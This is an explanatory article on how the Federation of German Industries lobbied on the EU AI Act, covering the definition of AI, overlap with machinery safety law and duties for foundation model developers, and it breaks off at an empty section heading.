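# The Federation of German Industries (BDI) and its lobbying on the EU AI Act

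## The BDI, the EU AI Act and the two sides of the dispute

The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) is the umbrella organisation of German industry. Based in Berlin, it lobbies both the federal government and the institutions of the European Union. Since 2020 it has tried to shape the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for artificial intelligence according to risk. The BDI accepts grading AI by risk, but it wants the Act to cover fewer systems, exempt products already covered by safety law from a second set of rules, place few duties on the developers of large AI models, and apply later. Consumer organisations and trade unions have instead pushed for duties that an authority can enforce against the companies that build and sell AI.

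### An association of associations

The BDI's members are sector associations, and companies belong to it only through them. According to the BDI's *Our mission Statement* (2023), it has 39 member associations, which speak for more than 100,000 companies with about eight million employees in Germany. Peter Leibinger, who chairs the supervisory board of the machine builder Trumpf, has been BDI president since the start of 2025, and the general assembly has re-elected him for a term that begins on 1 January 2027. Tanja Gönner, a lawyer, has been managing director since November 2022. According to the German Council for Sustainable Development's profile *Tanja Gönner*, she sat in the Bundestag for the Christian Democrats and later served as environment minister of Baden-Württemberg.

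The BDI's Presidential Board directs the content of all its work. Four of the vice presidents listed on the BDI's *Presidential Board* page for 2025/26 led associations in 2025 whose sectors have quite different stakes in AI law: Bertram Kawlath (machinery), Gunther Kegel (electronics), Hildegard Müller (cars) and Ralf Wintergerst (Bitkom, the association for software and telecoms). Machine builders worry about control systems that already need a safety check. Carmakers sell vehicles that the Act mostly leaves to older vehicle law. Software companies may develop AI models or build on other companies' models, and want to know which duties apply to them.

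According to its mission statement, the BDI bases its positions on the needs of its member associations and their firms, and on a commitment to the social market economy. Neither that statement nor the board's page describes how a draft gets from the members to a published paper, or who prevails when members disagree. The papers suggest that members add requests more than they trade them off. In the BDI's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689* (2025), a statement on the German law that puts the Act into effect, the federation asks that the motor transport authority keep charge of AI in cars and that the financial regulator supervise credit scoring even outside banks. The BDI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds requests about hospital bed planning and life insurance. Each of these looks like one sector's wish, and none burdens another sector much. Combining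 requests is harder when easing the rules for one member would burden another, as with the information that a model developer owes to firms building on its model. Members also lobby separately. Bitkom (2020) sent the European Commission its comments on the first plans for AI rules six days before the BDI published its own.

Few people write the BDI's AI papers. The October 2025 statement names Polina Khubbeeva, senior manager in the department for Digitalisation and Innovation, and Florian Pühl, then a student assistant there. The 2026 paper also names both. *KI-Regulierung*, by Grigorian, Khubbeeva and Klingel, lists AI, AI robotics, AI data centres and microchips in Khubbeeva's portfolio at the BDI. The BDI's web page for a 2025 position paper gives her a newer title, in innovation, security and technology. Steven Heckler, the department's deputy head, was the contact for the BDI's *KI-Systeme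 für eine effiziente, medienbruchfreie und Ende-zu-Ende digitalisierte Verwaltung nutzen* (2024), on AI in public administration. Because the staff is so small, much of the technical detail presumably comes from the member associations.

### How the Act works

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, set out its ideas in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the German industry paper *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), the Council, where the national governments sit, agreed on its version at the end of 2022, and the European Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023. The three then settled the text in closed negotiations called the trilogue.

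The Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do to people. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems. Disclosure rules apply to chatbots and generators of synthetic images or text, and most other systems face almost no new requirements.

One of the two ways an AI system can become high-risk is through the product it belongs to. Annex I of the Act (Annex II in drafts up to 2023) lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Section A of the annex covers machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, among other things, and their makers must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships. The requirements apply to these indirectly,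 because the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those sectors.

A system can also be high-risk because it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, access to public benefits, education, policing and the running of critical infrastructure. A system on this list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

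Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It must:

- run a risk management process over the system's whole life and control the quality of the training data;
- write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give buyers usable instructions;
- design the system so that a human can oversee it, and reach adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
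- pass a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the law, before sale;
- monitor the system afterwards and report serious incidents.

For most Annex III uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. For products under Annex I, it follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often involves a notified body, an approved outside tester. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written for the purpose, is presumed to comply. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work, have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

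The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks. Providers must document their models, give information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

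The original timetable spread all this over three years:

| Date | What was to start |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty to give staff basic AI knowledge |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses; disclosure duties |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

### Industrial AI as Europe's opening

The BDI entered the debate with *White Paper on AI of the European Commission* (2020), its assessment of the Commission's plans of that February. When the draft law followed, the federation welcomed the approach but criticized its definition of high risk. The BDI's 2021 article *EU rules for artificial intelligence* argued that the definition was so broad that less risky industrial applications would fall under the full set of requirements, which would deter small firms and start-ups above all. It also argued that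 rules based on European values could give European companies an advantage. A joint paper by the BDI and the employers' confederation BDA (2023) added that this would happen only if Europe also used AI's full potential for innovation, growth, productivity and jobs.

*Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU*, a 2025 paper by the BDI and the French business confederation MEDEF, gives the fullest version of the economic argument. The United States and China are investing heavily in chips, cloud services and applications. Europe lacks computing capacity on that scale, but it has machine builders, plant engineers and carmakers with long experience of embedded electronics and certified safety. The two federations therefore emphasise "edge AI", software that runs on the device itself, such as a robot or a vehicle. It reacts without the delay of sending data to a data centre,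 works offline and keeps data on site. On this view, European firms have their best chance of leading in AI by using it in products they already sell worldwide.

Rules designed for consumers fit such products badly. In its 2026 paper, subtitled "Industrial AI must be viewed as an opportunity, not a risk", the BDI applies this argument to disclosure duties. A person chatting with an online shop may not know that the other side is a machine, but a factory that buys an inspection system knows it is dealing with AI because it has a contract, technical documents and engineers who deal with the supplier. Another notice would protect nobody there and would still cost money. Much of that cost is the same whether a firm sells ten machines or ten thousand, so it weighs most on German industry's many mid-sized specialists.

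Lighter regulation is one of many requests in the joint paper, though, and most of the paper is about matters other than the Act. MEDEF and the BDI ask for swift delivery of the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, faster permits for data centres, cheaper electricity, shared industrial data and easier visas for skilled workers. They also want the EU to use its €1.3 billion Digital Europe Programme for cross-sector trials that produce methods other firms can copy.

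### The case for enforceable duties

Critics of this programme dispute its starting point. In its reply to the White Paper, the environmental federation DNR (2020) objected that the Commission seemed to regard falling behind in AI as the greatest risk. DNR argued that the EU is more than an economic area and that AI carries social, ecological and economic risks wherever it spreads. The consumer federation vzbv (2020) had a similar concern. It proposed that AI rules complement EU data protection law on profiling, scoring and the preparation of human decisions, and that the definition of risk include harm to society and to social groups.

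The argument for duties on providers is strongest when the harm falls on groups. Suppose a scoring system rates people from certain districts slightly too low. Each person loses little, perhaps too little to sue over, and cannot see the pattern from a single refusal. The provider has the training data and test results that would reveal the pattern. A right to complain does not help people who cannot know they have a complaint, so the law has to make the provider look for the fault before sale, record what it found and answer to an authority with the power to check.

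The same reasoning weakens the BDI's distinction between consumer and industrial uses. When one business sells another software for ranking job applicants, both sides are professionals with a contract, but the applicant is not a party to it. Trade unions have made this point about the workplace, and the European Trade Union Confederation called in December 2022 for a separate EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. The BDI's argument is much stronger for a system that checks weld seams than for one that allocates shifts, and "industrial AI" can mean either. For machines that can injure someone, the BDI answers that older safety law already provides enough protection, which is the claim at issue in the dispute over double regulation.

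The two sides also disagree about the role of supervisors. In its 2025 statement, the BDI asks the German authorities to promote innovation and investment as well as impose penalties. It prefers the federal network regulator to the data protection authorities, which it says have no experience with product rules and have not proved friendly to innovation. It also objects to letting authorities classify a system as high-risk against the provider's own assessment. Without that power, a provider could exempt its system from the high-risk rules simply by declaring that they don't apply, and it is hard to see what authorities could then enforce.

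### What keeps firms from using AI

If regulation holds industry back, firms that do not use AI should name it among their reasons. *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026), from the federal employment agency's research institute (IAB), reports that 24 percent of German establishments use generative AI, another 9 percent plan to, and 67 percent do not use it. The figures come from the institute's 2025 panel survey.

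Legal uncertainty was a reason for more than half of the EU firms that had considered AI but do not use it, according to official EU figures for 2025 in Statistik Austria (2026). Most firms without AI in the 27 member states, 86 percent, had never considered it. Of all firms without AI, 10 percent had considered it and dropped the idea for lack of expertise, 8 percent because of legal uncertainty, 7 percent over data protection and 5 percent over cost (firms could have several reasons). In Austria, the only country shown separately, lack of expertise also came first, at 15 percent, followed by legal uncertainty at 11 percent.

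German surveys agree fairly well with this. Firms surveyed by the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), the federal network regulator, named lack of time, a shortage of skilled staff and legal uncertainty as difficulties in using AI. In Baden-Württemberg, a centre of machine and car making, the economic research institute IAW (2026) found that establishments with no plans for AI mainly see no use for it. They also cite missing knowledge, poor fit with existing operations and legal uncertainty. The highest figure for legal concerns comes from a survey by the industry association Bitkom, in which 53 percent named uncertainty over legal hurdles, the same share as named missing technical know-how, and 51 percent named a lack of staff. Much of the gap between this 53 percent and the EU's 8 percent probably arises because the EU figure is a share of all non-users, including the great majority who never considered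 AI.

The best evidence for the BDI's position comes from a study for the employer-funded German Economic Institute, whose director is a permanent guest on the BDI's board. Scheufen (2025) found that companies with production abroad and companies that call themselves open to technology were more likely to perceive legal obstacles. The competitiveness argument rests on these firms, so their worries should not be dismissed because other businesses, such as bakeries, have never thought about AI.

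Even so, "legal uncertainty" is a poor measure of what the AI Act costs. The phrase can also cover copyright, liability and data protection. The Act's high-risk duties had not begun to apply when firms answered in 2025, so firms were reporting doubt about future rules, which clear guidance and finished standards might resolve just as well as fewer duties would. Most firms also do not want regulation to stop. When Bitkom (2025) asked 604 companies whether Europe should forgo new AI rules for ten years, 37 percent were in favour. The survey findings are close to those of case studies cited in the BDI's own paper with MEDEF, in which "the ultimate barrier is not technology but human capability" to make AI work inside a firm.

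These surveys all cover firms as users of AI, while the Act's heaviest duties fall on providers. A machine builder may use AI in its offices every day and still leave an AI function out of its next product because the conformity assessment would take too long. Testing that part of the BDI's case would require figures on products that manufacturers delayed, simplified or launched first outside Europe.

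## Which AI systems to cover: the narrow definition and double regulation

The AI Act's rules on AI systems, including its bans, do not apply to software outside the definition in Article 3(1), however that software is used. The BDI has pressed for a narrower definition since at least 2023 and has mostly failed. It has had more success with its complaint about double regulation, its term for having to comply with both the Act and an older law for the same product and risk. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly.

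### What counts as AI

The Commission's 2021 draft covered software built with machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, or statistical methods, which includes a lot of ordinary software. In August 2021, seven national AI associations, including Germany's KI Bundesverband, called the definition too broad in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The BDI published detailed comments that November. In the announcement, *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it saw "considerable need for improvement in many areas" but did not single out the definition. Its other article on the draft that year criticised the breadth of the high-risk category instead.

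The Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Position Paper on the EU Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (May 2022) explicitly called for the law to exclude algorithms without machine learning or self-optimisation, as well as linear models and established statistical methods. The Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, the banking associations' joint body, presented this joint paper as the view of German business, and it also appeared on the website of the Bankenverband, the association of private banks. Banks had a clear interest in the exclusion because lenders have long used such models to calculate credit scores. The paper names no signatories, so it is not evidence of what the BDI wanted at the time.

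In July 2023, the BDI and the employers' confederation BDA called for a definition of AI that includes only systems that continue to learn by themselves (*Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*). They argued that technology industry has used for years, for example in robotics, should not count as AI.

Read literally, the July 2023 wording would have excluded not only old robots but most of what people now call AI from the AI Act. Most machine learning happens before a product goes on sale. For example, an engineer trains a network on pictures of good and bad weld seams, fixes its parameters and installs it. The network then stops learning and judges seams in the same way until someone loads a new version. The developers of most chatbots also fix the model's parameters before release.

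Two months later, in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, the BDI asked for a milder definition of AI, a "machine-based system with learning capability" that works with elements of autonomy. Learning capability can include learning during development, so the weld inspector would count. The BDI also wanted the definition to be compatible with that of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, because BDI members sell worldwide. And it wanted the limits on the definition in the article itself, since Parliament had put them only in a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, which lacks the same binding force. The July and September demands are hard to reconcile, but the milder wording may have been tactical. In September the BDI was choosing among the texts that the three EU institutions had already put forward, because it assumed that nothing else could get into the law.

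The final Article 3(1) makes inference the key criterion. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Adaptation is optional, since a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Business did gain something from the final wording. *Die Forderungen der deutschen Wirtschaft zur Umsetzung der KI-VO*, a later paper in the name of German business that again lists no signatories, welcomed the definition as clearly narrower than the Commission's and close to the OECD's. It still asked the Commission to exclude conventional methods such as logistic regression.

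In February 2026 the BDI (2026) tried again to narrow the definition. It asked lawmakers to make adaptivity an essential characteristic of AI, to separate AI from static software that product law already governs. By adaptivity it meant, among other things, the capacity to adjust "parameters or behaviour" in response to a changed environment or new input data. This wording leaves unclear whether parameters must change during use, which would repeat the July 2023 definition, or whether it is enough for behaviour to change with new input, which would make even a thermostat adaptive.

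Lawmakers did not change the definition of an AI system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article 3(1) unchanged. If anything, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (published on EUR-Lex), supports a broad reading of the definition. It adds a list of AI types for use in approving testing bodies, and the list includes a code for symbolic AI and expert systems, which need not learn.

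There is a good case for the broad definition. Recital 37 of the amending law lists the risks that the high-risk rules address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A model with fixed parameters can present all of these risks. If the Act covered only systems that learn during use, a provider could leave its scope by freezing the model and shipping a new version every month. The ban on social scoring and the disclosure rules for chatbots would then no longer apply to the system either. The broad definition also places only a limited burden on industry, because being "AI" triggers few duties by itself and most of the burden comes with the high-risk category.

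The BDI has a better point about static controllers, which engineers can specify and test in full. A machine builder should not need a legal opinion on each one. But these controllers are different because people wrote their rules, and recital 12 of the Act already excludes systems that only carry out such rules. Moving that exclusion into Article 3(1), much as the BDI suggested in September 2023, would probably help machine builders more than an adaptivity test.

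### When AI in a product becomes high-risk

AI in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, explain how to apply both conditions. A part is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The failure test causes the most trouble, because a part can meet it even if nobody intended it for safety. The Commission's example is software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. Software that only plans the heating schedule is not, because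 a fault would at worst leave a room cold or raise the bill.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards. The Commission still counts such a product as one that needs an outside assessment, because the self-assessment is conditional. The manufacturer may assess a high-risk product itself, but Article 43(3) then requires it also to follow standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt in their place. If neither is ready, the manufacturer needs a notified body, which is an outside tester. Late standards therefore mean more work for these testers, which makes the BDI's worry about their capacity more serious than it first appears.

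In its September 2023 paper, the BDI wanted AI to count as high-risk only if it directly influences the safety-relevant parts that make the outside assessment necessary. The 2026 law partly meets this demand. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, and a product that needs an outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference no longer counts as needing one. Lawmakers conceded in recital 7 of the signed law that the old definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk. But they kept the failure test, under which a system is a safety component if its malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker intended.

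A high-risk product under Section A must meet both the Act's requirements and its own product law. Under Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply directly, including the classification rule, and the manufacturer's duties do not apply until the Commission writes them into the sector's rules.

### The argument over overlapping rules

The BDI objects to Section A partly because standards for the AI Act are arriving slowly, and manufacturers do not know where they will fit or contradict the standards their sector already uses. The BDI also wrote in February 2026 that notified bodies for cars, machinery and medical devices are already working at capacity, and that adding AI to their workload would delay products in sectors where Europe leads the world. The BDI therefore proposed merging the two sections and applying the Section B model to all of Annex I, so that AI requirements would enter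 each sector's law gradually. Under this proposal, no sector rule could demand more than the Act does.

The electronics association ZVEI made the same case in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), calling the merger a technical change that would spare industrial robots and other products a laborious double check. In a press release during the 2026 negotiations, the BDI's deputy director general, Holger Lösch, went further: he wanted applications already covered by machinery law excluded from the AI Act altogether.

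"Double check" overstates the problem somewhat. Under Section A, the Act's requirements are checked as part of the single conformity assessment in the product law. The Act also lets manufacturers build the AI-specific work into their existing risk and quality management. But manufacturers do face two sets of requirements, so the complaint has substance. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, "safety component" has its own meaning in the AI Act, independent of the definitions in the product laws. The same part could be a safety component under one law and not under the other, and its maker would have to document both classifications. Lawmakers also seem to have been unsure whether the laws overlap. In recital 37 of the 2026 law they wrote that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, and in recital 42 that applying both to machinery "might lead to overlaps".

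The BDI's argument that testers are scarce is a weaker reason for the merger. The BDI gave no figures for capacity, and one of its three examples, cars, is already in Section B. Moving a sector there can spare its notified bodies a second approval under the AI Act, but someone must still be able to test the AI. In their July 2023 paper, the BDI and BDA warned that notified bodies might build up expertise too slowly and hold up innovation, but they also wrote that mandatory third-party assessments cost money and hardly reduce risk. They wanted providers to certify high-risk systems themselves, with outside assessment only for especially risky uses in particular sectors. More staff at the notified bodies would shorten the wait but would not address the objection that the assessments bring little benefit.

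Opponents of the merger doubted that it would simplify anything. In an open letter of 11 March 2026, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung*, a group of organisations warned that moving high-risk products to Section B would fragment the rules, create new legal uncertainty and increase burdens in the long run. Under the 2024 text, for example, a supplier that sold one camera system to makers of lifts, medical devices and machines had to meet one set of AI requirements. After a full merger, it could have faced three, written at different times by different specialists. The BDI's ceiling would have prevented any of them from exceeding the Act's requirements, but they could still have differed from each other.

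Testing bodies share some of the BDI's practical concerns. TÜV Rheinland's lobby register entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), lists legal certainty, workable approval procedures for testers and a rapid build-up of testing capacity among the company's aims. It also says that simplification must not lower protection for consumers, safety and fundamental rights. Testing companies earn money from assessments, so their support for outside checks is no more disinterested than industry's opposition.

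KAN (2026), Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, supported strict rules because weak rules for manufacturers shift risk onto the people who work beside the machines. It argued that protection at work should come first from the machine's design, and from instructions and personal protective equipment only where design and technical measures are not enough. KAN also welcomed a change, included in the final law, that brings the manufacturer's quality management into the assessment of Section A products.

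Lawmakers gave the BDI part of what it wanted on testers. Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law may assess AI under the Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if their existing approval covers certain competence requirements. They must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028. Lawmakers did not adopt the BDI's requests for a single approval procedure that does not depend on each sector's law, or for the removal of the codes by type of AI technology.

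### A forklift before and after the 2026 change

The 2026 law moved only machinery from Section A to Section B. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, sets out the trade union case against the move. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift with AI that detects an imminent collision and applies the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Nothing in the truck's records shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

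A forklift is machinery, and a system that brakes to avoid hitting people plainly has a safety function. The Commission's draft guidelines give a close parallel, a vision system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. It is less certain that the law requires an outside assessment. In the Commission's reading, that depends on whether the system is among the products for which Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, prescribes stricter assessment. If it is not, the braking system was never high-risk and the 2026 change makes no difference to it. If it is, this is what changes:

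| | 2024 text | After the 2026 change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the braking system high-risk? | Yes | Yes |
| Where do the maker's AI duties come from? | The AI Act directly | The Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it |
| When do they start? | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Does the warehouse have duties as a deployer under the Act? | Yes | No |
| Can authorities impose the Act's fines? | Yes | No |

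Lösch had asked for machinery to be excluded from the AI Act. The law instead obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic logging, and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must therefore cover the record that was missing in the union example. They do not have to reflect the Act's duties for deployers, so only general workplace safety law applies to the warehouse operator's use of AI in its forklifts.

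Ståhl and Romani write that the Act's obligations "no longer apply" to AI safety components in machinery and that the safeguards are in limbo until 2028. This overstates the immediate loss, because the obligations had not started to apply and the same law postponed them to 2 August 2028 for every product in Annex I. If the Commission delivers on time, forklift drivers will wait no longer than they would have if machinery had stayed in Section A.

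The unions' concern about what happens if the Commission does not deliver is much harder to dismiss. In Section A, the duties begin on a fixed date, whatever the Commission does. For machinery, they begin only when the delegated act applies, and the amendments to the Machinery Regulation provide no fallback if the act is late. The act's content is also undecided. It must "ensure a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, but this wording does not set the upper limit that the BDI wanted or give the unions the guarantee they want against weaker protection.

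Existing machinery law covers part of the gap. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and deals with software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI. Ståhl and Romani object that it has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the Act's, for example on data governance and bias. A general duty to build a safe forklift gives its maker a reason to test whether the camera recognises people half hidden by boxes, but it does not specify, as the Act does, what the training data must cover or what the system must log. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks using current technical standards even before harmonised standards exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

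Standards are also supposed to cover the transition. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows those written for the AI Act is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They are right, at least for now, because the Machinery Regulation has no separate requirements for high-risk AI to which the presumption could apply until the delegated act takes effect. Until then, manufacturers may still follow the standards, but those that ignore them break no AI-specific rule.

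Eleven product laws remain in Section A, covering toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. For these, lawmakers chose a more limited remedy than the merger. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as a particular duty in the AI Act. It may limit that duty accordingly, as long as overall protection does not fall. A medical device maker that objects to double regulation will therefore have to identify the specific duty that is duplicated.

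## Whether developers of foundation models should have binding duties

The Commission's 2021 draft tied a developer's duties to what an AI system is for, such as stopping a robot or ranking job applicants. Foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, have no single purpose at release. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), the Council's French presidency in 2022 wanted some duties for general-purpose AI that could end up in a high-risk system, and the Czech presidency later that year wanted all the high-risk requirements to apply to such AI. In June 2023 Parliament proposed Article 28b, which gave duties to the developer of every foundation model, regardless of how it was later used. The BDI rejected the article. The final Act still has binding duties for these developers, though fewer than Parliament wanted.

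### Article 28b and the BDI's reply

Article 28b would have required developers to look for reasonably foreseeable risks before release, reduce them and document any that remained. These included risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Models would also have had to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability and "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct them. Developers would have had to give firms building on their models the documentation and instructions those firms needed to meet their own duties. For generative models, Parliament added requirements for safeguards against illegal output and a public summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

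In their July 2023 paper *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the BDI and BDA rejected high requirements that apply regardless of risk. They argued that a developer cannot identify, let alone prevent, every potential risk of every application. They also saw no economic sense in holding all models to high standards of predictability or interpretability when only a few special applications need them. They wanted developers to be free to rule out the use of their models for applications with particular risks.

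In September the BDI argued more generally, in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, that responsibility should lie with "the entity determining an AI system's intended purpose". Suppose one firm uses a language model to summarise maintenance reports and another uses the same model to advise nurses on doses. An invented number would be a nuisance in a maintenance summary but dangerous in advice on doses. The second firm knows that nurses use its tool, and it can test the tool on real cases and restrict what it answers, while the model's developer may not know that the tool exists.

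The BDI then went through the article paragraph by paragraph. It asked lawmakers to limit the risk assessment to known, concretely identifiable risks, and two sentences later asked them to delete the assessment. It wrote that governments, not companies, should define and evaluate risks to democracy. It argued that a developer could not build in the right safeguard beforehand because whether output is illegal or protected speech depends on the context. On copyright, the two federations wanted a discussion in July of whether the summary was feasible and what "sufficiently detailed" meant. By September the BDI wanted the duty removed, partly because EU copyright law already lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining. That is a weak reason, since rights holders who have opted out still need a way to find out whether a developer used their work.

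But the BDI did not ask for foundation models to stay outside the Act. In July, it and the BDA said that consumers' fundamental rights needed legal protection and that the EU's approach should ensure that foundation models also conform to European values. In September, the BDI accepted that the final text needed "a suitable strategy" for these models. It also accepted limited duties to pass on information, for example about explainability, so that no company in the chain could monopolise information that others need to comply.

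### Risks that only the developer can test for

Nobody can foresee every use of a foundation model, but Parliament had asked developers to address only reasonably foreseeable risks. Developers can test for some of these without knowing the customer, such as whether a model writes convincing fraudulent messages, finds security holes in software or gives worse answers about some groups of people. Writing in Le Monde (2023), critics of the French, German and Italian governments warned of such risks, saying that foundation models could produce false information and take unwanted actions, leading to disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents.

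Firms that build on a model are badly placed to find its faults, because they usually access it through an interface and see neither the training data nor the developer's test results. If a thousand firms use the same model, each would have to repeat much of the same testing with less information than the developer has, and only the developer could retrain the model. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models called it "myopic" to place all the burdens on application developers, and pointed out that model developers often have more bargaining power in contract negotiations (Stanford CRFM, 2023).

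This matters most when the downstream firm has duties of its own. For example, a software company might use a model it has bought access to in a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is high-risk, so the company must deal with bias in it. If the model's developer won't explain how it selected and filtered its data, the company can test the finished tool, but it can hardly explain or fix a bias that comes from the model. A large carmaker might be able to negotiate a contract that entitles it to this information, but a company with thirty employees probably couldn't.

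It is therefore sensible for the developer to test a model's general capabilities and for the firm that chose a particular use to test the model for that use. The BDI's argument supports making the firm responsible for its own tests, but it doesn't justify exempting the developer from testing.

### Whose interest the position served

Many companies in the BDI's member associations build on other companies' models, or will, and parts of the September paper reflect their interests. Parliament's Article 28a protected small firms and start-ups against unfair contract terms, and the BDI wanted the same protection for larger companies that cannot negotiate on equal terms. But it also criticized the paragraph that required developers to write documentation for downstream firms, which it read as shifting those firms' own obligations onto the developer. The requirement was narrower than that, and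 the documentation was close to the information sharing that the BDI said it wanted.

Another business lobby, the DIHK, weighed these interests differently (DIHK, 2023). It is the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, to which several million German firms belong by law. It too considered Article 28b disproportionate and its risk assessment unrealistic, but it insisted on binding transparency rules for foundation models because smaller firms must be able to rely on what the developer tells them. It added that the voluntary code of conduct agreed by the G7 governments that autumn should not replace such rules.

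The BDI's position helped model developers most directly, but industrial firms had reasons to support it too. Article 28b also covered companies that specialise a foundation model into a generative system, so a manufacturer adapting a model for its own customers might have become a regulated developer. Bosch's venture arm, the retail group Schwarz and SAP had also invested in Aleph Alpha, a developer of large language models in Heidelberg, in a funding round of more than $500 million, according to The Decoder's *Aleph Alpha raises more than $500 million in Series B financing round*. Small firms that buy access to a model and need information from its developer had the least to gain.

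### The paper from Berlin, Paris and Rome

By November 2023 the negotiators were discussing a two-tier plan, with basic duties for all foundation models and further duties for the most powerful. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF had opposed the plan in a letter to the negotiators. A day later, according to Agence Europe, the German, French and Italian governments circulated a joint paper against rules for the models themselves.

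The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which are technical data sheets describing the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body could draw up guidelines. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first, though they might follow later. The governments justified this much as the BDI had justified its objections, arguing in passages quoted by TechInformed that the danger lies in what people use AI for and not "in the technology itself".

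The evidence does not show that the BDI ever endorsed pure self-regulation. Neither of its 2023 papers proposes voluntary codes in place of law, and the September paper accepts information duties within the Act. Opposing two tiers also does not mean opposing every duty, since someone could reject the upper tier and keep the lower one. Still, the letter supported governments that were about to ask for less law than the BDI had accepted in September.

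Other business groups lobbied in the same weeks. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs, wrote to the Commission on 24 November about foundation models. In a *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023), companies and associations asked lawmakers to confine the rules for general-purpose AI to systems deployed in high-risk applications, and said that external testing regardless of risk was unworkable. BusinessEurope (2023), the European confederation to which the BDI belongs, worried that stricter product liability would expose developers to lawsuits in addition to their obligations under the Act.

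### Who persuaded Berlin

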